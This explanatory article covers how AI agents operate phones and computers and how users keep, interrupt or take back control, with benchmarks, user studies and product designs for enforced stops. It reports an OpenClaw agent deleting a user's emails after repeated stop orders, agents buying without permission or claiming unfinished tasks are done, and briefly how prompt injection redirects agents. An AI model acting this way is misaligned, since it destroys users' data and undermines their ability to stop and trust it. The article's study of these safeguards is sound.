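# Taking back control from AI agents that operate your phone or computer

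## How an agent operates a phone or computer

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It reads the screen and sends clicks, taps and keystrokes. The user states a goal in ordinary words and the agent works out the steps. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) defines such agents as those built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which plans the work and generates the actions.

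Older automation followed scripts that someone had to repair whenever a layout changed. A GUI agent doesn't need a script. It also doesn't need an API, the channel through which one program can call on another, which many programs lack. GitHub (2026) made this point when it added screen control to Copilot, its coding assistant, which can now work in old or purely graphical software that it couldn't otherwise operate. Working through the screen is slow, though. Zhang and colleagues give the example of sending an email, which takes one call through Outlook's API but a series of menus and form fields through its windows.

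The agent therefore uses the same controls as the device's owner, often on the same device and sometimes at the same time, which leads to the difficulties over control.

### An order for milk and eggs

On some Android phones, a user can ask Gemini, Google's assistant, to fill a grocery cart in a shop's app. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user types or says what they want, such as milk and eggs. Gemini may first ask for details, and it may show a plan for the user to correct. It then opens the app in a virtual phone, a second screen that exists only in software on the real one, and fills the cart there. The user can watch this screen live or do something else. The user places the order at the end, and if they don't, the items may stay in the cart.

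Google says Gemini can make mistakes such as tapping the wrong item, adding the wrong quantity, reporting a task as finished when it is not, and buying something without permission.

### The loop of capture and action

The same order can run on a laptop, on the shop's website, and the makers' documentation for developers shows what goes on underneath. The model takes in pictures and text and puts out text. Around it runs an ordinary program that can capture the screen and send input to the operating system. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is explicit that the model has no direct connection to the computer. One round goes like this:

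1. The surrounding program captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, together with the user's request. (In Anthropic's version the model usually requests the picture, as one of its actions.)
2. The model proposes an action from a fixed set. Anthropic's set has 17 members, among them clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and waiting. To find the milk, the model might propose a left click at (640, 60). The numbers count pixels from the top left corner of the picture, and in this example the shop's search box lies there.
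3. The program carries out the action. If it shrank the picture before sending it, it first scales the numbers back up to the real display.
4. The program captures the screen again and returns the new picture. From this the model works out whether the click reached the search box, and it proposes the next action, which is to type "milk".

The loop runs until the model replies without proposing an action, which counts as the end of the task, or until the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's sample code sets that limit at ten. Google's documentation for its models, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces, describes the same arrangement for browsers, phones and desktops.

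Many agents receive both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured list that the operating system keeps of what is on the screen, including the label, type and position of each button. Screen readers for blind people use the same tree. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that check whether an action worked by comparing the tree and screenshot from before it with those from after it.

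The model sees the screen only through screenshots, so it has no information about what happens between them. If the user closes the shop's tab while the model is still generating its next click, the click can land on whatever is now in that spot. The gaps between screenshots are longer when the model batches its actions. Anthropic's models often put several actions into one reply (click the search box, type "milk", take a screenshot), and the surrounding program runs them in order without going back to the model. The program stops the batch if an action fails, but a click in the wrong place may not register as a failure. Because a batch can complete a whole multistep task, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to put the confirmation before each action in the batch. The company also says that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking.

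Every action the model proposes passes through the surrounding program, which can block it. The user's stop button can therefore work without the model's cooperation.

### Pointer, focus and permissions

An ordinary desktop has one pointer, the arrow that the mouse moves. Only one window at a time has focus, which means it receives whatever anyone types.

An agent working on the user's desktop ordinarily shares the pointer and keyboard focus with the user. In Anthropic's toolset, the typing action doesn't specify a destination, so the text goes wherever the focus is. A click sent without coordinates lands wherever the pointer is. If the user has clicked into an email since the agent's last screenshot, text meant for another window can end up in the email. A voice feature in Google's Mac app, which writes or edits text on spoken request, works in a similar way. When several windows are open,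 Gemini acts in the one that is active when its response is ready, according to Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac*, and this may not be the window in which the user spoke.

Depending on the operating system, some agents can work without sharing the user's pointer and focus. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could work in the background on a Mac in May 2026 but needed the foreground on Windows, according to the blog post *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026). Typing in another window while Codex worked was therefore a problem on Windows but not on a Mac.

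Operating systems also restrict which programs may watch the screen and press buttons in other programs. On macOS, an agent needs Screen Recording permission to see the target app and Accessibility permission to click and type in it, as OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains for Codex. On Android, a single permission lets Gemini read and operate the screens of other apps, and the user can set it to always allow, ask every time or refuse. Codex and Copilot also show their own prompt before they start on a new app, and the user can approve that app once or permanently.

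These permissions determine which apps the agent may see and operate, but they don't distinguish between actions inside an app by their consequences. If an agent is allowed to scroll through the shop's page, macOS therefore also allows it to press the button that places the order.

### Why the agent acts as the user

A shop's website may not distinguish an agent's clicks from the user's. When someone signs in to a website, the browser stores a token and sends it with later requests, and the site treats requests with that token as coming from the account holder. An agent that works in the user's own browser sends its clicks through that browser. It doesn't need a password if the user has already signed in, and it can also use the saved address and payment card.

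OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* presents ChatGPT's ability to work in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is signed in, as a convenience. The company's Codex documentation warns that sites may treat the agent's clicks and forms as the user's own, so it advises people to review them as if they had taken the actions themselves. Google makes users of its phone agent responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

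Access to the user's accounts also makes prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, an email or an image. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow such instructions even when they conflict with the user's. Google gives the example of an injected command that changes the delivery address. It built Gemini to ask for confirmation before a change like that, but it doesn't promise that its safeguards will always work.

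An agent that uses a separate browser does not inherit the user's existing logins. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own browser state, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The user can then decide site by site which accounts the agent can use, but has to sign in to them again.

### Terms for stepping in

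All these agents are semi-autonomous, meaning they can carry out many steps alone while a person can still direct, stop or replace them. In the grocery order, the agent searches the shop and fills the cart by itself, but the user can still change the order or finish it by hand.

An intervention is anything a user does during a task to change what the agent is doing, such as telling it to switch to oat milk. Watching the live view and closing the chat are not interventions, because neither changes what the agent does. Gemini keeps working in the background after the user closes the chat, so a user who expects it to stop may come back to a full cart.

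An interruption is an intervention that pauses, stops or redirects the agent without the user taking over the task. The message about oat milk is an interruption, and so is tapping "Stop task" when the agent has put twelve cartons in the cart.

In a takeover, the user operates the device or does the next steps of the task instead of the agent, for example by tapping "Take control" and choosing the eggs. The user can take over unprompted or at the agent's request. Gemini may pause and request a takeover when the app requires a password or payment details, and Google acknowledges that Gemini sometimes requests one for steps it could have done alone.

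Handback is the return of control from user to agent after a takeover. For example, the user might sign in to the shop, swap the eggs for a cheaper box, and then let the agent carry on with the rest of the list. The screen and the cart no longer match the agent's last capture, so the agent needs a new one before it does anything else.

Button labels do not always distinguish interrupting an agent from taking over. In OpenWork, an app whose agent operates desktop programs, "Take over" pauses the agent's input, "Continue" hands control back and "Stop" ends the task, according to OpenWork's *Use desktop apps*. A user who presses "Take over", looks at the cart and presses "Continue" has only interrupted the agent, but if they change the eggs in the cart before pressing "Continue", they have taken over. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, from July 2025, already listed interrupting the agent,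 taking over its browser and stopping the task as separate options.

Effective control is the user's actual ability to change or stop what the agent does. Perceived control is how much the user believes or feels they can direct what happens. A stop button that does nothing may increase perceived control as much as one that works.

### Availability in late 2026

Several large companies now offer GUI agents, with limits on country, device or subscription. Google announced computer use for Gemini on the Mac on 19 November (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*), for paying subscribers in the United States (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*). Google's phone agent is a beta feature for adults with a Pixel 10 or Galaxy S26 in the United States, or a Galaxy S26 in Korea, and it works only in English and in selected apps. OpenAI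 has computer use in its ChatGPT desktop app and is also seeking hospitals and clinicians as customers, for work such as copying details from a medical record into an insurer's portal (OpenAI, 2026, *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams*). GitHub opened a public preview of computer use for macOS and Windows on 1 October. Anthropic sells the capability to developers, and its Claude Cowork could take direct control of a computer before Gemini could, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini readies agent to drive your Mac and ‘organize your files’*. The availability of these agents does not show how many people use them.

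### Four views of how users should keep control

Designers handle control in four main ways, and many products combine them. The first approach holds that only one party should control the device at a time and that the user should have a stop the agent cannot ignore. The second gives the agent its own space, such as a background window or a cloud computer. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes the cloud computers that come with OpenAI's Dots. In the third, the agent does the work and calls in the user when needed, such as for a password or a payment. In the fourth, the user sets limits beforehand and checks the work when convenient. OpenAI presents its ChatGPT Work agent in much this way in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, with the user deciding what the agent may access and when it needs approval.

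## How a person and an agent get in each other's way

A control conflict is a situation in which user and agent act on the same device, or mean to, in incompatible ways. There are four kinds:

- Both use the same pointer or focus.
- The screen changes between the agent's capture and its action.
- Both change the same file, form or account.
- The agent pursues a goal the user did not mean or has since dropped.

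A safeguard against one of these often does nothing about the others, so the mechanisms matter.

### The same pointer or focus

A person and an agent can disrupt each other's work even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose the user is writing an email while the agent fills a grocery cart in a browser on the same laptop. The agent brings the browser forward to click on the shop's page, which moves the keyboard focus there, and the end of the user's sentence goes into the shop's search box. When the user clicks back into the email, the agent's typing goes into the email. Dragging is even easier to disrupt, because one party has to control the pointer from start to finish. A nudge of the mouse halfway through can drop a file in the wrong folder.

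A person and an agent don't compete for the pointer and focus if the agent works in a separate workspace that has its own. Otherwise they have to take turns, or the agent has to use methods that need neither the pointer nor focus.

### A screen that changes before the click

A click based on an old screenshot can go wrong like this (the numbers are made up):

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | The surrounding program captures the screen. The shop's "Add to cart" button is at (640, 410). The model starts working out its next action. |
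| 1 s | The user drags the email window across the screen. Its "Send" button now covers (640, 410). |
| 3 s | The program clicks at (640, 410), as the model proposed, and sends a half-written email. |

Real gaps between capturing the screen and acting on it tend to be longer. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average gap of 6.5 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2. The screen can also change without the user doing anything. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late and can cover the spot an agent is about to click (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Atomicity for Agents*).

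One safeguard is for the program to check the screen again just before it clicks. At 2.9 seconds it takes a new picture and compares it with the one from 0 seconds. A different button is now at (640, 410), so the program cancels the click and sends the new picture to the model. The program has to make this comparison itself, because waiting for the model to confirm the click would take several more seconds, and the screen could change again in that time.

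Xu built a check of this kind, which compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows in less than a tenth of a second. It stopped the agent's action in all 180 trials in which another program opened a window during the gap. That is good for security, but some of those windows were banners in a corner that covered nothing the agent needed. On a desktop where someone is working, a check this sensitive would probably halt the agent all the time.

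Jiang and colleagues tested a similar check inside the browser, which records changes to the page while the model computes its next action. They added it to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran 14 cases in which a page changed at the wrong moment. The agent went wrong in all 14 without the check and in none with it. Instructing the model to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds, and it too can stop the agent over harmless changes, such as an advertisement refreshing.

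The other safeguard ties the input to a named window, or better, to a named button in that window. The click then goes to "Add to cart" in the shop's window wherever the user has dragged the email. If the user has closed the shop, the click fails. Jiang and colleagues compared ten browser agents. The three that address page elements by name resisted every change of layout, while the seven that click at coordinates failed on every one.

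All ten failed when the content changed but the layout didn't. In one case, the instruction was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. The "Buy" button hadn't moved, so a click tied to it still bought the ticket. An agent interface therefore needs both safeguards, and the fresh check would be most useful if it covered only the target and whatever the decision depended on (here, the price).

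### The same file, form or account

A separate workspace doesn't prevent this conflict. Suppose the agent finds no milk in the cart and starts looking for some. Meanwhile, the user adds milk from their phone. The agent then adds it too, and the order has twice the milk. The damage is harder to spot in a spreadsheet. The agent opens the file, and the user then corrects a figure in another window and saves. When the agent saves its own version, it overwrites the correction with the old figure, and nothing on either screen looks odd.

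Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and Jiang and colleagues use it as their model for stale clicks. In Unix-style file systems, a program may check a file by name and then open it by name, and another program can put a different file there between the two steps. Programmers usually prevent this by keeping a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or by combining the check and the use into a single operation. An agent could similarly save a file only if it hasn't changed since the agent read it. A web form may not support such a check, but the agent can at least reread the page right before submitting.

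People who share a document can also disagree about the agent. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), one participant expected conflicts if one user switched off an automatic agent task that another found helpful.

### A goal the user didn't mean or no longer has

The agent receives the user's goal as text, which may be ambiguous or leave out things the user takes for granted. Someone who asks for "a dozen eggs" can end up with a dozen boxes of eggs. Checking the screen won't help here, because the agent clicks exactly where it intended to.

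Users also change their minds, and then it matters how they let the agent know. A typed message can't affect the model before its next round, and the actions already in a batch may run first. If the user just closes the shop's tab, the model gets no message at all. The next screenshot shows that the tab is missing, and because the instruction is still to fill the cart, the agent may open it again. Even a plain order to stop may not work: an agent running on OpenClaw kept deleting a user's emails after the user told it to stop. (InterruptBench, a benchmark, tests how agents handle requests that change in the middle of a task.)

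An interface could reduce these conflicts by treating the user's actions in the agent's window as a possible change of plan. If the user closes a tab, for example, the agent would ask before reopening it.

### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks seldom test for such conflicts. They typically give the agent its own machine, set up the task in advance, and provide one instruction at the start. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), from an Alibaba project to build an open computer-use agent, describes five ways in which a person's own computer is more demanding. The list draws on what the team learned in moving from benchmark machines to real ones.

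The user and the agent share control. The user may keep working, so the agent can't rely on having exclusive use of the pointer, the keyboard or the focused window, or treat every change on the screen as the result of its own actions.

The other four points are more specific:

- The screen keeps changing while the model reasons, sometimes because of apps that have nothing to do with the task.
- Users clarify, correct and add to their requests along the way, and the agent has to follow them without losing track of the overall task.
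- The window that matters may be in the background, so the agent has to specify which window it wants to see and act on.
- The machine comes with old tabs, similarly named files and expired logins, some of which only the user can sort out.

In a shopping task in their tests, Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's model, was working on an Amazon page in a background window but took a screenshot of the whole desktop. The screenshot showed the login page of another shop, Taobao, which was in front. Qwen then brought Amazon forward and took another screenshot. GPT-6 Astra captured the Amazon page directly. Qwen's extra steps took a little time, and they would also have taken keyboard focus from a user typing in the front window.

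Zhou and colleagues deal with shared control by ranking the agent's input methods from least to most intrusive. The agent first tries to operate a control through the accessibility tree, which doesn't move the pointer or bring the window forward. If that doesn't work, it sends a click to a position in a particular window. It uses the pointer in the foreground only as a last resort, and is supposed to coordinate with the user first. Not every app supports the less intrusive methods, and a click sent to a window may still work only if that window is in front.

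This order seems sensible, but there is little evidence yet of how well it protects the user. The results on real devices cover only four macOS tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra completed all four and Claude Opus 5 completed three. The tests measured completion and cost, but not how often an agent had to fall back on the foreground or got in someone's way.

### How much disturbances cost

Some benchmarks disturb the agent on purpose. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine common disturbances, none of them an attack, to each of OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks, which run in a virtual machine. This makes 3,321 tasks. The disturbances are pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles across the screen, overlapping windows from other apps, accidental touches of the mouse, minimised apps, a lost network connection and an unexpected login check.

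The table gives success rates in percent for the nine models tested. The last column is the average over the nine disturbances. It is a little lower than the paper's average, which also counts the undisturbed run.

| Model | Undisturbed | Accidental touch | Minimised app | All nine disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
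| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 18.1 |

Every model did worse on average, but I would not lean on the individual figures, and neither should a designer.

 

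With accidental touches, GPT-4o completed about eight fewer of the 369 tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B about six fewer. UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed about 29 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and failed most tasks even when nothing disturbed them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.7 out of 100 on a newer version of OSWorld that gives partial credit.

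When an accidental touch opened a menu or a window closed, agents often mistook the change for a result of their own last action, or turned to whatever had just appeared. One agent was creating a file when a menu opened, and it went on to deal with the menu. A user who uses the mouse while an agent is working causes the same sort of unexplained change.

Sun and colleagues tried to fix this with a second model, the "onlooker", which describes each screen change to the first. Together with extra training, it raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate under accidental touches from 22.5% to 24.4%. But the success rate without disturbances rose more, from 24.2% to 27.8%, so these figures don't show that the method helps with touches in particular. It might be simpler to have the surrounding program record the user's clicks and keystrokes and pass them to the model with the next screenshot.

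Phone agents have similar trouble. In *D-GARA* (2025), interruptions cut the success of AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained to operate interfaces, from 60% to 27%.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents running on newer models, six on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, with 42 types of disturbance. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All seven passed fewer tasks when disturbed. The best, Self-Operating Computer, dropped from 85.6% to 71.4%. The worst affected, a phone agent called AppAgent, dropped from 14 of 35 tasks to 3. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the same ten-step limit, so the disturbances didn't make the tasks impossible.

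Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, caused the largest relative loss, 35%, compared with 16% for changes in how the screen looked. Incoming calls and notification banners reduced the success rate on the phone to zero, but the 35 phone tasks were spread over seven types of disturbance, so this result rests on very few tasks.

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of runs in which an agent avoided unsafe actions. It fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for the agent on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. A disturbed agent may therefore do damage as well as fail at its task, which is a reason to pause it when something unexpected happens.

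In all these benchmarks, software produces the disturbances. A real user might disturb the agent more often than the software does, but might also notice when the agent is in trouble and help.

### What users report

For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) went through 1,850 Reddit posts and kept 221 that described problems with GUI agents. They then held 30- to 40-minute interviews with 14 people who had used such agents.

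Many of the problems were about goals. One interviewee asked for a spreadsheet and got a survey. Another user wanted flights on the 19th and 26th, but the agent selected the 18th and 27th. An agent ordered two items without telling the user. Someone asked about the weather, and the agent started operating the computer.

Other reports describe similar conflicts over a shared device. An agent clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. Agents were too slow to click buttons that appear for only a few seconds. One interviewee complained that the agent "occupies my UI interface" while it works, which wore out their patience even when the agent was efficient. Another found it hard to stop an agent partway through a task.

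Users often expressed frustration, much of it about speed. One user reported that an agent took over two hours to do a job they could have done in three minutes. Others resented having to confirm steps and solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), and felt they might as well do the task themselves. Users also had many worries, including whether an agent would stay logged in and where its screenshots went. Some feared that an agent would delete their files, but they did not report that this had happened.

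Users had worked out their own protections:

- One used a feature of Xiaomi phones that hands over blank data in place of the real information.
- Some ran the agent on a second device or in a virtual machine, or confined it to a single folder.
- Some watched it closely and stepped in when a step looked risky.
- One set time limits and caps on how much text the model could process.
- One kept agents away from sensitive business documents altogether.

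These measures address different conflicts. A second device protects the user's pointer, focus and local files. It doesn't help when the agent misunderstands a request, and if the device is signed in to the same shop account, the agent can still order the wrong thing. Watching the agent closely can catch almost any problem, but it takes up the time the agent was meant to save. Users are setting up these protections themselves, which suggests that products should offer blank data, restricted folders and spending caps as ordinary settings.

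The study can't show how often these problems happen, and Zhang and colleagues say they didn't design it to. Their search terms included "mistake" and "fault", and they discarded posts that weren't about problems, so the 221 posts out of 1,850 don't represent a 12% failure rate. Nobody knows how many tasks went smoothly and never led to a post, and people are more likely to write about a lost recording than about a shopping cart that an agent filled correctly.

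The interviews also can't show what share of users have a problem, only that it exists and what it is like. They covered fourteen people, twelve of them men and many working or studying in technology. The interviewers based their questions on the Reddit posts and asked whether the same things had happened to the interviewees, which makes those problems more likely to come up. To estimate frequency, researchers would need records of ordinary use, including uneventful tasks, with the user's input and the agent's side by side.

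## First view: one controller at a time, with a stop the agent cannot ignore

The simplest way to prevent conflicts over a device is to let only one party use it at a time and let the user take it back at any moment. The idea is older than today's AI agents. Designers faced the same problem with software that lets people in different places share one screen, which dates back to the 1960s.

### Floor control

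*Toward High-Performance Knowledge Workers* (Engelbart, 1982) describes AUGMENT, an office system in which a user could share their live screen with others, usually during a phone call. The user could also pass control to a colleague, whose commands then acted on the user's programs and files. An agent working in its owner's accounts is in much the same position as that colleague.

Ordinary programs were designed for one person at the keyboard and could not detect that several people were using them, so people had to take turns. Researchers call the right to type or point "the floor", as in a debate, and the rules for passing it on "floor control". *Floor control for multimedia conferencing and collaboration* (Dommel and Garcia-Luna-Aceves, 1997) defines floors as temporary permissions that guarantee exclusive use of something shared. One purpose is to reduce race conditions, faults that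 depend on which of two actions happens first, such as an agent's click landing on "Send" because the user has just moved a window.

In the late 1980s, researchers at the University of Calgary built a screen-sharing system that let each group choose its own rule for who had control, according to GroupLab's *Share*. The table lists the main rules, along with free access, which means having no rule. The last column shows what each would mean if one party were an agent.

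| Rule | How the floor changes hands | With an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit release | The holder gives it up. | The user has to wait until the agent is done. |
| Pre-emption | Anyone can grab it. | The user can take over at once, but the agent can also grab control from the user. |
| Round-robin | The holder passes it to the next person in a fixed order. | The user gets a turn after every step, wanted or not. |
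| Pause detection | It becomes free when the holder stops typing. | The agent loses it whenever the model is computing, and the user loses it by stopping to think. |
| Central mediator | A third party assigns it. | The program around the model could do this. |
| Free access | Nobody holds it. | Clicks and keystrokes get mixed up. |

The user should be able to take control from the agent at any time, and the agent should have to wait until the user gives it back. Between colleagues, it's fair for anyone to take control.

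Floor control was never popular. Greenberg and Gutwin (1998), in *From Technically Possible to Socially Natural Groupware*, say it led to either unwieldy turn-taking interfaces or "cursor wars", in which people fought over the cursor. It also ruled out a lot of normal teamwork. In a study they cite of small design teams around a table, 45 to 68% of the activity on the shared paper involved more than one person at once. This counts against floor control for people sketching together, but less so for someone who has handed a grocery order to an agent and doesn't want to fill the cart as well.

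### The case for a single controller

If only the user or the agent can act at a time, their input can't collide. The end of an email the user is typing won't go into the shop's search box, and the user can't drag a window under a click the agent has already planned. The two also can't overwrite each other's changes to a file on that computer. Some conflicts remain, because an advertisement can still load late and the user can still add milk to the cart from their phone.

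Exclusive control doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the goal, so this view also includes a stop. The surrounding program can refuse to carry out any more of the model's actions, which works whether the model has misread the request, lost track of it or started to follow a prompt injection. A developer can also test a stop key repeatedly and expect the same result each time, which no one can promise for a model's response to the word "stop".

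### Claude Code's lock and Esc key

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to this design when it operates apps on a Mac. Suppose a developer asks it to find out why a settings window cuts off its bottom row of buttons. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* (the CLI is the command-line interface, a text window in which the developer types requests), the task goes like this:

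1. Claude Code asks for permission to control the app and shows how many other apps it will hide.
2. At its first action on the screen, the session takes a lock. Any other Claude session that tries to use the screen gets an error naming the session that holds the lock.
3. Claude Code hides the other apps. The text window stays visible so that the developer can follow along, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots.
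4. A notification tells the developer that Claude is using the computer and that Esc will stop it.
5. Claude resizes the settings window until the buttons disappear, and takes a screenshot.
6. Claude Code brings the hidden apps back and shows a second notification.

If the developer presses Esc at any point, in any app, Claude Code aborts the current action, restores the hidden apps and returns control. Esc also closes dialog boxes in most programs, so Claude Code doesn't pass the key press on to the app in front. Anthropic does this for security, because a prompt injection could otherwise use the key to dismiss a dialog. Withholding the key press also lets the developer stop the agent without accidentally cancelling an open dialog.

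The session keeps the lock until it exits, even if the task is finished or the developer has pressed Esc. A second agent therefore can't start using the screen just because the developer has stopped the first. The drawback is that a finished session left open in some forgotten window shuts out all the others. (If a session crashes, Claude Code releases its lock automatically.)

The lock enforces floor control between Claude sessions, but Claude Code mostly relies on the user not to touch the mouse or keyboard while Claude is working. Anthropic doesn't describe anything that blocks the user's input, so a developer who moves the mouse while Claude is dragging the edge of the settings window can presumably still spoil the drag. Hiding the other apps makes this less likely, because it leaves the developer little else to work in. It also limits the damage from a bad click, which can't land on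 "Send" in a hidden mail program.

### Codex's locked use

OpenAI's Codex also enforces the rule against people, but only when the owner is away from their locked Mac and sends Codex a task from another device. If the owner has enabled what OpenAI calls locked use, Codex checks that the request belongs to an active task and can then briefly unlock the Mac to operate its apps. While the Mac is unlocked, Codex covers every display and blocks local use.

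If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It also suspends automatic unlocking until someone unlocks the machine by hand, which normally takes the owner's password.

Here any touch works as a stop, so nobody has to remember a key or find a button. The feature seems to be meant mainly to keep passers-by out of an unlocked computer, and reacting to every touch makes sense for that purpose. But a cat on the keyboard would also stop the task, which would then have to wait until the owner got home.

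The same reaction would be a nuisance on a Mac that someone is using, because people often touch the mouse without meaning to interrupt the agent. A milder version might work better there, with the agent pausing when the user touches the mouse and resuming when the user tells it to.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage email, run programs and browse the web. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. Users can send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp.

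Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had tested the agent for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. In February 2026, she told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026).

The agent started deleting emails. At 6:00 p.m., Yue sent a message asking what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running it. She later wrote to the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta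 AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and that it wouldn't happen again.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, reports hundreds, while International Business Times UK reports thousands. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the researcher Kate Crawford, at a trade fair in Barcelona, spoke of the entire inbox being deleted. Crawford's account may be an overstatement, since one of the commands in Yue's screenshot spared recent emails and those on a list to keep.

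Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent replaces part of a long task's record with a summary when the record exceeds what the model can take in at once. The real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and by Yue's account the agent lost her original instruction when it did. The agent may then have gone back to what it had been doing in the toy inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks with the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

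The agent ran commands instead of clicking, so it was not strictly a GUI agent, but stopping it poses the same problem. An instruction lost in compaction can explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent was hard to stop, because Yue's later messages were new.

### A message and an enforced stop

A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model receives it and acts on it. An enforced stop goes to the surrounding program or the operating system, which stops carrying out the agent's actions regardless of what the model would have done next.

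When a message arrives during a task, OpenClaw's default is now to pass it to the model at the next break between rounds, according to its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The message does not abort a command already running, according to another part of the documentation. If the model can't receive the message during the task, OpenClaw holds it until the task ends.

In February, the default may have been worse. openskynet, whose documentation appears to be a copy of an older version of OpenClaw's, always holds messages until the task ends by default. It isn't clear which setting Yue's agent used. If it was this one, the agent didn't ignore her, because the model didn't receive her messages while it was deleting. In that case, a more obedient model wouldn't have stopped either, although news reports suggest that remedy by mostly describing an agent that disobeyed.

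OpenClaw does have an enforced stop that works by message. When a user sends one of certain phrases alone, the program itself aborts the task. Version 2026.2.24, released within about two days of Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of phrases and allowed punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The list now also includes "stop don't do anything", so three of Yue's four messages should stop the agent today. The release notes describe the change as an expansion of the list, so some other wording might have worked that evening, but a user watching their emails disappear shouldn't have to guess it.

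Stop phrases have other weaknesses:

- The match has to be exact. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so it would go to the model as an ordinary message.
- The program has to check who is sending the phrase. It didn't always do so, and a security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), warned that unauthorised people could trigger OpenClaw's stop.
- The abort may not reach everything. For processes that the agent has started in the background, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end them, which again depends on the model's cooperation.

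Killing every process on the machine, as Yue did, avoids all three problems. But it also ends programs unrelated to the agent, and it can't recall a request that has already reached the mail server.

Other agents treat messages similarly. In Replit's coding agent, a follow-up message either goes to the model while it works or waits for the next turn, according to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. Both options are useful for a correction such as "make the button blue", but neither stops the agent, so an interface should have a stop button separate from the message box. The stop button should appear on every device from which the user can give the agent work, and should also end anything the agent has started in the background.

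### What the user gives up

Under strict turn-taking, the user can't use the device while the agent works. That hardly matters for a one-minute test, but it matters a great deal for long jobs, such as one that a Reddit user complained took an agent over two hours. Anthropic has moved away from exclusive control in its desktop app. According to its article *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude now works in background windows by default on recent versions of macOS, and users must choose "Full control" in the settings to let it take over the screen. Anthropic doesn't give its reasons for the change, but presents it as a way for people to keep using their computers.

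Claude Code's Esc key works in any app on the Mac, but the user also has to be at the Mac to press it. Yue had her phone in her hand and still had to run to her computer. A remote stop can be just as reliable as a key if the program handles it, though it depends on the network. If the connection is lost, the agent could pause until it returns, at least before deleting or sending anything.

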